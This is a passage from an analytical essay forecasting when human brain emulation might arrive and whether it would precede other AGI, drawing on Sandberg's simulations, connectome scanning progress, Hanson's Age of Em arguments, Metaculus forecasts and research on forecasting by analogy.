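| Hardware forecast | Runs that never succeed | Quartiles of the successful runs | Chance of emulation by 2064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, levelling off | 20% | 2053, 2064, 2080 | 40% |
| Older data, levelling off | 51% | 2047, 2059, 2074 | about 29% |
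| Exponential, no limit | none | 2101, 2115, 2129 | very low |

With the older data, 51% of runs fail, so there is no year by which emulation becomes more likely than not. The median date moves from 2064 to 2059, but the medians alone are misleading because they count only successful runs. Only about 25% of all runs have succeeded by 2059. The failures may explain the earlier median. Runs that need the most computation tend to succeed late, and when they fail instead, the median no longer includes them.

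The exponential curves remove the failures but follow the slower long-term trend in computing, so the median date moves to 2115. Sandberg says other data and curves do not drastically change his conclusions. This is hard to accept for the median date, because changing the shape of one curve moved it by half a century.

Sandberg warns against treating the 20% as a serious bound on the probability of emulation. It reflects current guesses about how much computation a brain needs and how far computers will improve. It leaves out the possibility that nobody can compute what a brain does, or that no scan can capture the details that matter, because he thinks nobody can estimate how likely this is. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that one of these obstacles rules out emulation would have to lower the 40% to 36%.

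Sandberg also calls the simulation "merely a convolution of given prior distributions", meaning that it combines probabilities he chose beforehand, which he says were his own guesses. Running it 100,000 times makes the arithmetic precise but adds no evidence about brains.

### The scan and the genome project

Sandberg based the ten-year estimate for scanning on an analogy with the Human Genome Project. He considered scanning to be basically engineering and thought it might take about as long as that project, roughly a decade. A single past case doesn't show how much the time could vary, so he added a standard deviation of ten years. As a result, about one run in ten completes scanning within two years of starting, while about one in fifty takes more than thirty.

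The analogy is weakest on what the scan has to record. Geneticists knew they were looking for a sequence of four chemical letters, but nobody yet knows which molecules a brain scan must capture at each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out the risk that researchers will scan a brain, discover that they missed something important, and be unable to scan it again because the first scan destroyed it.

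The analogy fits falling costs better. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. In September 2026, *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by Google, the research institute HHMI Janelia and others. A proofread version was already available in 2025. The map contains about 166,700 neurons (*FPGAFly*, 2026), and a human brain has about half a million times as many.

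Zanichelli and colleagues report that imaging a human brain in a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at present speeds. Proofreading would also take a huge amount of work. One complicated mouse neuron can take 40 hours to correct, compared with 19 minutes for a typical fly neuron, but a Google system called PATHFINDER has reportedly made proofreading 84 times faster. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses, may also reduce the cost of imaging. The LessWrong post estimates that an improved version could scan a human brain in a year with 16,000 much simpler microscopes.

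Ten years from the start of serious work therefore still looks possible, but only for a project with billions of dollars. Sandberg limited the budget for computers but set none for scanning, which now looks like a bigger problem than the ten-year timeline. His starting date also needs updating. It was supposed to mark the change from small exploratory scans to industrial scanning of whole brains, but nobody has begun industrial scanning of whole human brains at the resolution needed to see synapses. If the start is equally likely at any time between now and 2044, the average start moves from 2029 to about 2035.

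### What the fly models can do

The scan is only useful with rules for simulating how the neurons behave, and the best test of such rules so far is in the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from an earlier connectome of a female fly's brain. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The researchers adjusted a single number, the strength of a synapse, until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in a neuron that controls feeding. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model was right on 91% of 164 experimental predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, which is striking for a model with one adjustable number. However, its neurons are silent until stimulated, unlike those of a living fly.

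In March 2026 Eon Systems, in which Shiu holds equity, connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the simulated fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae, and reports that its behaviour was 91% accurate. That figure appears to come from Shiu's earlier test, which involved no body, so it is little evidence of how closely the simulated fly's movements match a real fly's.

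After the September announcement, people posted videos of the male connectome playing computer games and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how these worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from the senses through the connectome to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber could play only the track its creator had trained it on, and made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, people had trained flexible software on top of the connectome, and the connectome hardly mattered.

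Mineault also explains why a better demonstration would be difficult. The connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties. Modellers have to guess these, take them from earlier experiments, or fit them to data. These estimates seem to work better for some behaviours than others. In *The cyborg fly* (2026), reflexes still work when the connectome drives an artificial body, but coordination needs stand-ins.

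Fly brains are also easier to emulate because they closely resemble one another and their wiring accounts for much of what they do, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. Emulating a fly from a fixed map of its brain would therefore be weaker evidence about emulating humans than the number of neurons alone would suggest.

The worm is a less encouraging example. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986, but nobody has faithfully emulated it. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who leads the State of Brain Emulation project, attributes this to a lack of data. A crawling worm twists too much for researchers to follow its neurons, and the best recordings cover about half of them for a few minutes. This is a reasonable explanation, but the shortage of recordings gets worse in larger brains. Light cannot reach deep enough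 into a mouse's brain to record all its neurons, so researchers would have to infer much of their activity from their structure, which nobody has yet shown to work.

### Why the rules for learning matter

Eon's fly cannot form a memory because its connections never change. Most emulation research so far has the same limitation, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. They understand much less about how synapses become stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and how new ones form and old ones disappear over days and weeks. Without these slower changes, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't learn a job or remember yesterday's conversation.

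The slower rules are hard to discover because researchers would need to watch individual synapses change over hours or days in an intact brain. The microscopes with enough resolution need dead tissue, so researchers can image each synapse only once. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and destroy batches at different times to see what had changed. The LessWrong post estimates that this would cost about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million. The author made these rough estimates with a lot of help from an AI model, and nobody knows how many measurements would be enough.

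Small errors in these rules could also have large effects. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, but antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all affect emotion or memory by changing the brain's chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble the original person at first and gradually become less like them, much as someone might change after years on a drug.

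Definitions of emulation differ on whether it must include learning. The revised web version of the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists the minimum requirements as nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, different cell types, at least simple model neurons, and realistic timing. Schons says in his essay that any viable emulation must also include changes in wiring due to activity. A fly model that cannot learn could meet the first definition but not the second, so a forecaster has to choose one before giving a date.

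### Hardware looks less like the bottleneck

Hardware was the most common bottleneck in Sandberg's runs. Eleven years later, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, not hardware or algorithms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model with fairly simple neurons would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory. Schons translates this into roughly 20,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost $600 million, which is within Sandberg's range of budgets.

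Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 such processors. The model ran at about 1/120 of real-time speed, mainly because of delays in communication between the chips. The simulation tested the computers but did not emulate a particular person's brain, because the researchers had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual neurons.

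If simple neuron models are enough, the necessary hardware is nearly available. If an emulation must track individual proteins, it would need around 10³³ operations a second, and Sandberg's runs suggest that this may never be affordable. The fly models support the lower end of the range, but only for brief behaviours that involve no learning. Learning depends on molecular processes, though a model might be able to summarise their effects without simulating every protein.

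According to Sandberg's analysis, if the computers were ready first, there would be less warning before human emulation and more copies once it worked. But the usual plan is to emulate a fly and then a mouse before trying a human, and a working mouse emulation would be an obvious warning even if computers had been ready for years.

### More recent dates

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain the size of a fly's within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and dates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His late-2040s date is therefore more comparable to Sandberg's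 early dates than to the median of 2064. It also assumes that prices fall, since he extrapolates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices.

The two forecasts also concern different kinds of emulation. Schons expects the first models to combine data from many individuals, so they would represent a generic human brain without anyone's memories. Sandberg's requirements start with a scan of a single human brain. A copy of a particular person would presumably arrive later than Schons's date for the generic model. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole process dramatically, because much of the work involves handling tissue at speeds set by chemistry and physics.

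In May 2026, an article from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, described human emulation as "likely a few decades away" and repeated the estimate of three to eight years for the fly. This adds little independent support, because one of the institute's researchers co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report. Sandberg was one of the expert advisers on that report.

The 173 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a combined estimate of November 2073. The page for a related question, Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), shows the same estimate with a range from January 2042 to 2207. The 2019 question asks only when emulation will happen, so some forecasters may have assumed that it will. If they did, the estimate implies a chance below 50% of emulation by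 November 2073, as Sandberg's median does for 2064.

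## Dividing the probability between emulation and other AI

The probability that emulation will be the first route to human-level AI depends on when other kinds of AI are expected, as well as on when emulation is. Given Sandberg's median of 2064 for emulation, it would probably come first if other AI were expected in 2150, but probably not if other AI were expected in 2034.

### Hanson's 5% and 80%

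Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made the fullest case for planning around emulation. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the economy that might follow once companies can copy and run "ems", his word for working emulations of particular people. He expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 5% overall. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, he implicitly gave them about a one-in-six chance (5/30), though this inference is rough because both figures are minimums.

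On 9 July 2019, Hanson raised the unconditional figure to 80% in his post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, now part of *Our Future*, an online collection of his essays. He also offered to bet on it at even odds.

The 5% is a share of future situations, whereas the 80% is the chance that the book will be a useful guide to one particular period. Hanson defined that period using two values, D and X, that he left unspecified. Within the first D doublings of the world economy after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, he expects a time when more than X% of world income pays for em work. Nobody can score the forecast until he specifies D and X, though he wrote that the scenario would still be "pretty relevant" if ems earned only 10% of world income. Some of the rise from 5% to 80% may come from the change to an easier question.

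The 80% also covers cases in which other AI comes first. If other AI could do most jobs by 2034, ems became as cheap as workers in 2080, and ems earned 15% of world income by 2090 in an economy like the one in the book, Hanson would be right. The order mattered more to his case in 2016. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, lists slow progress in other kinds of AGI among the book's most important assumptions. The 2019 argument was meant to rely much less on that assumption.

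### Why old technologies sometimes survive

Hanson starts from contests between technologies. In some, the winner takes nearly everything. Asphalt carries the great majority of road traffic, although gravel may cover a lot of road surface. Air-conditioning has replaced fans and thick walls in most buildings in rich, hot places. In others, the old technology keeps a large share for a very long time. People still walk, build with wood, wear cotton and buy paper books.

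He explains the difference by comparing the new technology's average advantage with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. Hanson gives no formula, but a simple model shows the idea. If the advantage follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the old technology keeps the uses where the advantage is negative, and their share is

Φ(−m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an average advantage three times the standard deviation, the old technology keeps about 0.1% of uses. With an average advantage of half the standard deviation, it keeps 31%.

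Mental work covers a very wide range of tasks, and both people and software vary widely, so Hanson expects s to be large. He compares mental work with physical work, where machines have steadily displaced people for a long time but people still do many important tasks by hand. He observes that technologies that completely replace their rivals tend to arrive all at once, from one or a few key innovations, whereas he expects software to improve through many small ones.

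Hanson sees one serious problem with this argument. Computer hardware keeps getting better at every task while human brains stay the same. An advantage that applies to every task raises m without raising s, so software could come to beat people at almost everything. Ems would remove this advantage because they would run on the same hardware as the software they compete with. Hanson therefore expects ems to displace human workers quickly, take back many of the jobs that people had lost to software, and keep a good share of them.

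Hanson still has to explain why software copied from brains could compete on equal hardware. His essay *How Does Brain Code Differ?* offers a reason. A programmer can write a separate module for a new problem, but the skull has very little room, so evolution had to reuse what was already there in increasingly compact and general ways. Hanson thinks the result is a tangled but very well organised system that doesn't decay as people adapt it to new uses, while artificial code becomes fragile and programmers end up rewriting it. He expects brain code to manage broad problems with many connections, and artificial code to handle the details.

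### What language models do to the argument

General-purpose language models are a hard test for this theory. Hanson mainly compares brain code with code that people write by hand, and he mentions only in passing that statistical analysis of large datasets produces "a few parts" of artificial code. Language models come almost entirely from such analysis. Their abilities lie in billions of learned numbers that nobody can easily divide into modules, so they resemble his description of brains more than his description of software. They also do many unrelated kinds of mental work with one network. In the bell-curve model, that suggests a larger average advantage for artificial code and less variation between tasks, which would leave a smaller share for brain code.

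Language models also weaken Hanson's case for expecting other AI to develop slowly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several. He argued that most innovation consists of many small steps, that earlier AI booms had also produced impressive demonstrations, and that most of the value in tools comes from specialised ones. He also extrapolated from what AI researchers had told him about the pace of progress in their own fields. A field that had covered a tenth of the distance to human ability in twenty years, for example, would need another 180 at the same pace. This extrapolation fails if a single method starts to work in many fields at once, as happened with language models.

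Hanson made a related bet that the GPT line of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. By October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave him a 1% chance of winning. Revenue is a poor measure of intelligence, but the bet was a fairly direct test of his view that the latest boom resembled earlier ones.

Parts of his argument have held up. He thought it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find a key insight and suddenly outperform everyone else, and several companies have instead improved similar systems step by step. People have also adopted AI much faster for some tasks than for others, which fits his emphasis on variety. But neither observation shows that an em could compete with the AI available at the time.

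The cost of running ems makes that doubtful. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the LessWrong user djbinder estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, while running at up to about five times human speed. Its work would then cost tens to hundreds of times as much as the same work by a person, and the gap with other AI would be wider still. Equal access to hardware doesn't help ems much if they need far more of it for each task. Metaculus forecasters expected an hour of an emulation's subjective time to cost about $7,620 at first, with a range from $138 to $381,000. That price would have to fall about 250-fold to match a worker paid $30 an hour, and only then would Hanson's D doublings begin. Hanson could reply that hardware prices have fallen by larger factors before, but cheaper chips would also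 lower the price of running other AI, so they alone would not close the gap between the two.

### Forecasts of which comes first

Metaculus has asked since November 2016 whether emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* resolves as "yes" only if a "functioning, lasting, sane" emulated human, based on direct simulation of the connectome, exists before any other digital system equals or surpasses people in most or all core mental abilities. If neither exists before 2060, the question resolves as ambiguous, though until an edit in October 2018 it would have resolved as "no".

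The combined forecast was 2% in October 2024 and 1.5% that December, with a range from 1% to 3%. In October 2025 Metaculus showed 1.3%. The difference between 2% and 1.5% could be rounding, and the number of forecasters rose only from 429 to 434 over the following ten months. The decline is therefore weak evidence that anybody changed their mind, and the low level of the forecasts is more informative.

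Hanson has made at least two bets on the order of arrival. In one, he bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett that ems will come before "de novo" AGI, meaning AGI not copied from a brain. Barnett put the question to Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and as of October 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

In the other bet, Hanson and Joshua Fox agreed to wait until artificial minds at or above human level control more computing power than ordinary human brains do, including the brains' own computation. If emulation-based minds then control more of that power than other AGI does, Fox pays Hanson the value at that time of $3,000 invested in a stock-market index fund. If other AGI controls more, Hanson pays Fox. The bet is void if the terms make little sense by then.

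Accepting even odds implies that Hanson gave emulation at least a 50% chance of dominating first. He argued that rebuilding a complex system from scratch is hugely expensive when an existing one already contains so much detailed adaptation, and that the world economy has adapted to the details of human minds, which emulation would preserve. Language models complicate this argument because they can acquire much of what people know without anyone scanning a brain. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains a good deal of what people have worked out about language, law, medicine and one another. Fox and Hanson's rule settles borderline cases by whether an AI is closer to a copy of one brain's connections or to the general algorithms in AI journals. Language models are clearly closer to the algorithms, so they would count for Fox.

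Other writers mostly agree with Fox. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an introduction for general readers, reports that researchers tend to expect the first AGI to come from another route. Djbinder goes further, finding "essentially no overlap" between the dates forecast for emulation and those forecast for AGI. Experts' earliest dates for human emulation are in the mid-2040s, and usually refer to a simulation that runs for a few seconds. Djbinder expects AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. A very large increase in funding could bring emulation forward, but djbinder thinks this is unlikely before AGI.

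Even with AGI to help, djbinder thinks emulation would take about a year or more, because much of the work is physical:

- Working out how neurons compute and change would take 3 to 12 months. Each batch of laboratory neurons needs one to three months to mature before an experiment can start.
- Scanning and emulating at least one mouse, then checking its behaviour, would take 2 to 4 months.
- Preparing, imaging and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

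These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they would take 7 to 20 months, before allowing for serious setbacks. Metaculus forecasters seem to expect a longer wait. In November 2025, on a question by Aldred (2024), they gave a 1% chance that human mind uploading will have happened by five years after AGI.

### Working out the chance that emulation comes first

"No overlap" is a reasonable summary of the likeliest dates, but it leaves out the tails. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2045 or never, and in many of Sandberg's runs emulation arrives in the following decades. The chance that emulation comes first is the sum, over all periods, of

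P(emulation arrives in the period) × P(no AGI by then).

The first factor comes from Sandberg's distribution, which includes the 20% of runs in which emulation never arrives. The second comes from Alexander's quartiles up to 2045. He doesn't divide the remaining 25%, so the table assumes that the chance of no AGI halves every twenty years after 2045, to 12.5% in 2065 and about 6% in 2085. The table uses the middle of each period, with 2037 for the first row and 2092 for emulations after 2080.

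| When emulation arrives | Probability | Chance of no AGI by then | Emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 1.9% | 44% | 0.8% |
| 2040–2053 | 18.1% | 24% | 4.3% |
| 2054–2064 | 20% | 16% | 3.2% |
| 2065–2080 | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| After 2080 | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Never | 20% | | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | about 11% |

The answer is about 11%. More than half of that comes from futures in which neither technology exists until after 2053, so the answer depends heavily on the assumed tail. Alexander's probability of no AGI falls from 50% in 2034 to 25% in 2045. If it kept halving every eleven years, the answer would be about 8%. If the whole 25% meant that AGI never arrives, the answer would be about 20%, and there would also be a 5% chance that neither technology ever arrives.

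### Why the Metaculus figure is lower

The 11% is more than eight times the Metaculus figure of 1.3%. Part of the gap arises because the Metaculus forecast is effectively conditional on at least one of the technologies arriving before 2060. This leaves out futures in which both arrive later, where emulation has a better chance of coming first. With the same inputs, there is about a 7% chance that emulation arrives before both AGI and 2060, and an 89% chance that at least one of the two technologies arrives by 2060. Dividing 7% by 89% gives about 8%.

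Sandberg's inputs are also twelve years old, and serious work on scanning is starting later than he assumed. Moving all his dates six years later, to match the delay in the average start, reduces the 8% to about 5%. This probably overstates the effect, because a late start on scanning doesn't delay computer hardware. On the other hand, the Metaculus terms require an emulation to stay sane for long, which Sandberg's model doesn't test separately. Those terms may also set an easier standard for other AI than Alexander's 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Both differences should make the Metaculus figure lower than the calculated one.

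The multiplication also has the weakness of treating the two dates as independent. A long war, a depression or a halt in the improvement of computer chips would delay both technologies, so futures with no AGI in 2060 would often have no emulation either. If, for example, AGI is also late in half of the 20% of Sandberg's runs in which computing power levels off too low for emulation, those cases account for 10 of the 25 percentage points that Alexander gives to AGI after 2045. Only 15 points remain for the 80% of runs in which emulation succeeds, so the chance of a late AGI in those runs is about 19%, not 25%. The total in the table would fall from 11% to roughly 9%.

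Some causes would delay AGI or emulation but not both. If AGI is late because nobody can work out how to design general intelligence, emulation might still succeed, since it copies a design that already works. A ban on advanced AI could also exempt emulation research. Alexander's quartiles exclude an international pause, so the table leaves out the futures in which emulation may be most likely to arrive first. A 5% chance of a ban long enough for emulation to arrive first, whenever emulation is possible at all, would raise the total from 11% to about 15%. But a ban that restricted chips would also restrict emulation, which needs thousands of them, and few governments would be likely to maintain a ban for several decades.

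Most of these corrections lower the probability, though they don't produce an exact number. For the question as Metaculus defines it, a probability between 1% and 5% seems easier to defend than 11%. Without the 2060 limit, the figure should be somewhat higher, because nobody knows much about a world that still lacks AGI in 2070. Hanson's old offer of even odds on which kind of AGI would dominate first now looks much too favourable to emulation.

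### Emulation if there is no AGI

A forecast of emulation by 2053 supposing there is no AGI can be much higher than a forecast that emulation comes first. *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a very small prediction market, showed a 38% chance. Under the assumptions in the table, there is about a 20% chance that no other AGI exists by the start of 2053. The chance of both a human emulation and no AGI by then would be

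0.38 × 0.20 = 0.076,

or about 8%. Someone who finds emulation fairly plausible in a world without AGI can therefore still consider it unlikely to come first.

The 38% is higher than Sandberg's unconditional 20% for emulation by 2053. The difference may mean little with so few traders in the market, but conditioning on the absence of AGI could raise or lower the probability. No AGI by 2053 might mean that computing had stalled, which would make emulation less likely. It might also mean that governments had stopped AI development and that some of the money and researchers had moved to brain research.

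Emulation could also arrive early and still come after AGI. If AGI arrived in 2034 and helped scientists emulate a human two years later, emulation would come second, even though it arrived nearly three decades before Sandberg's median. So a forecaster who expects emulation sooner because AI is improving quickly should not also raise the chance that emulation comes first.

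## Choosing and testing an analogy

Sandberg used the Human Genome Project to estimate how long brain scanning would take, and Hanson used asphalt, cotton and paper books to argue that ems would keep a share of mental work. Each chose his own past cases, and different cases could have led to different forecasts. Researchers have tested a few ways of choosing cases, but on much nearer-term questions than the arrival of AGI.

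### Asking experts for several analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a procedure to stop forecasters from settling on the first analogy that suits them. They illustrated the problem with an oil refinery that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved in Eastport, Maine. Officials compared the site only with Milford Haven, a British port that had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

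The procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the new case and, if possible, a list of ways it could turn out.
2. The administrator recruits experts, ideally at least five, who probably know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as they can, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert notes similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case.
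5. The administrator derives a forecast using a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating.

One expert, asked about a hostile bid for a telephone company, listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3) as analogies. The bank takeover, the highest-rated analogy, matched the outcome "succeeds at or close to the offer price", so that outcome became the forecast.

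Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, which they disguised where necessary. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, artists occupying a gallery, and two countries quarrelling over a dam. Experts chose from three to six possible outcomes, so random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, compared with 46% for the procedure, which did better in seven of the eight conflicts.

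Forecasts based on one analogy were 38% accurate, compared with 56% when the expert supplied two or more. When the expert also had direct experience of the closest analogy, accuracy reached 60%, though only 23 forecasts met both conditions. But experts with at least five years of experience in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

The fixed rule also helped. In 22 cases, experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, and 25% of these forecasts were right. Applying the rule to the same analogies would have given the right forecast 45% of the time.

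Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and people who can recall several similar conflicts may be better forecasters anyway. Even if the procedure produced the whole gain in accuracy, the forecasts were wrong more than half the time. Anyone converting such a forecast into probabilities should therefore hesitate to give the closest analogy's outcome a probability much above 50%.

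The test is also weak evidence about forecasting technology. A few people usually decide how a conflict ends, and the experts chose from a short list of endings that did not specify timing. A technology forecast usually has to give a date or a quantity, which depends on thousands of buyers over many years. The best results came from experts with direct experience of a similar case, and nobody has experienced the arrival of AGI.

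In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues tested forecasting by analogy on questions closer to technology adoption. A European government had subsidised laptops for students and paid for internet training for parents. Experts forecast how many people would take part and how quickly. Those who first recalled analogies had an average error of 87.0%, compared with 95.0% for unaided experts, a relative reduction of 8.4%. The study used a simplified procedure in which the experts made the final forecasts themselves, and they recalled only about one analogy each.

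Analogies helped on three of the five questions, but the overall gain depends on one, about how many weeks it would take for half the students to join. If that question is excluded, the average error is about 72% with analogies and 65% without. Five experts who met over dinner and pooled their analogies did much better, with an error of 43.3%, but they were a single group of highly experienced people, and collaboration made no difference in Green and Armstrong's test.

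### Kahneman's curriculum committee

A forecaster who knows of many similar cases can use them as a reference class, without having to choose the closest one. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes coming across the idea in the 1970s, while leading a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how much longer the draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

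Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished, and could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the current team slightly below average. Fox had known this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate, but hadn't connected it with the project. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

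Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called the team's method, forecasting from its own plans and progress, the inside view. They called forecasting from the record of similar projects the outside view. Fox's answer can be written as explicit probabilities of 40% for never finishing, 60% for finishing in seven to ten years, and almost zero for finishing in the two years everyone expected. Kahneman recommends starting with such a base rate and then adjusting it for what is known about the particular case, which here meant making the forecast slightly more pessimistic.

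He also calls the accuracy of the eight-year forecast "surely a fluke". Fox was relying on memory, and an earlier account quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* puts the chance of failure at 50%, not 40%. If Fox was thinking of ten teams and four had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 12% to 74%. But even a rough forecast was enough to show that two years was far too short.

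### The Bass model of adoption

For a new product, the useful thing to borrow from past cases is often a whole curve of sales over time. Companies commonly use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. It divides buyers into innovators, who decide for themselves, and imitators, who are more likely to buy once others have. If m is the number of people who will eventually buy and Y is the number who have bought so far, the rate of new purchases is

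dY/dt = p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y),

where p measures innovation and q measures imitation. Both terms contain m − Y, the number of people who have yet to buy, so sales fall as the market fills up.

Suppose 1,000 firms will eventually buy a product, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 when time is measured in years. In the first year there is nobody to imitate, so 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 firms buy. In the second year, the number is

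0.02 × 980 + 0.4 × (20/1,000) × 980 = 19.6 + 7.8,

or about 27. Another 37 firms buy in the third year. Annual purchases peak at 110 in the ninth year, when the total passes half of the 1,000.

Forecasters can't estimate p and q from a product's sales before it launches, so they borrow them from older products. In one case, researchers asked managers whether satellite television subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. Borrowing m makes less sense, because two products can spread at the same pace through markets of very different sizes. Forecasters usually estimate m from surveys or population figures instead.

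### How well borrowed curves predicted sales

In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) tested this practice on American sales data. They fitted the Bass model to 23 products launched before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders, and used the results to forecast sales of 21 later products, such as digital cameras and smartphones. The errors below are the average miss as a percentage of a product's average annual sales.

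| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known afterwards | 14% |
| The best single analogy, identified afterwards | 30% |
| Average of all 23 older products | 53% |
| Average of the five most similar products | 53% |
| The single most similar product | 65% |
| One older product picked at random | 69% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics, from two studies | 69% and 103% |

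The 14% shows that the Bass model could describe most of these products fairly well once their sales were known. The difficulty was choosing p and q beforehand. A good analogy often existed, since the best one would have given an error of 30%, but the researchers couldn't identify it in advance. They compared products on 13 attributes, including portability, price and whether a small business would find the product useful. The most similar product was not a significantly better analogy than a random one.

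Averaging several products helped more than choosing one carefully, and most of the benefit came from the first five or six. Green and Armstrong instead found that the most similar analogy gave 46% accuracy, compared with 39% or 40% for four ways of pooling all the analogies. One possible reason is that their experts knew the cases well enough to judge which similarities mattered, which a list of attributes doesn't show. Another is that averaging two sales curves gives a plausible curve, while conflict outcomes such as a strike and a settlement have no meaningful average.

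Real forecasts would probably have larger errors than these, because Goodwin and colleagues estimated m from the new products' actual sales, which nobody would know at launch.

Much of the error arose because the market had changed. The later products had higher values of q, perhaps because the internet helped word of mouth spread or because prices fell faster. A statistical method that estimated q from a product's attributes underestimated it by 0.26 on average. In the example with 1,000 firms, raising q by that amount would move the halfway point from the ninth year to the seventh. Older products contained no information about this change, so comparing against them more carefully would not have revealed it.

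Choosing an analogy from the same industry did not help much either. Goodwin and colleagues analysed published figures for 54 products, from farm equipment to consumer electronics, and found no significant difference in p or q between industries after allowing for launch date, market size and the length of the sales record.

### Analogies that misdirected forecasts of demand

Forecasters who borrow an older product's sales curve also assume that the new product will sell. Goodwin and colleagues excluded older products with fewer than five years of sales figures, and point out that this favours successful products. Many technologies never sell well. Wymbs and Schnaars (2004), in *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, studied the video telephone, an extreme case of a product that the press expected to succeed but few people bought. They concluded that growth often takes longer and reaches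 a lower level than expected, and that products that depend on a complex system face more obstacles than stand-alone products.

In *Forecasting the future of technology by analogy*, Schnaars (2009) examined two of the method's longest-running examples in the twentieth century and found that both analogies misdirected forecasters more than they helped them gauge demand. Two prominent failures can't establish how often analogies fail, and the longest-running examples may be an especially unfavourable sample. People stop forecasting demand once it arrives, so an analogy repeated for decades is likely to be one whose prediction hasn't come true.

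Whether a forecast looks right can also depend on when someone checks it. Schnaars's earlier book *Megamistakes* describes the computerphone, a telephone combined with a personal computer, as a product that failed to interest consumers. *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a collection of passages from the book, lists it among the failed predictions that later came true, since smartphones now do much the same thing. *What lessons from Megamistakes continue to apply* gives fax machines, which sold well only after many false starts, as an example of a forecast that was wrong mainly about timing. Such an error would still have hurt a company that had built a factory for the first wave of fax machines.

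### The dispute over reference classes

Goodwin and colleagues knew they were comparing consumer electronics with other consumer electronics, but it is much less clear what AGI should be compared with. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, have argued about this for years.

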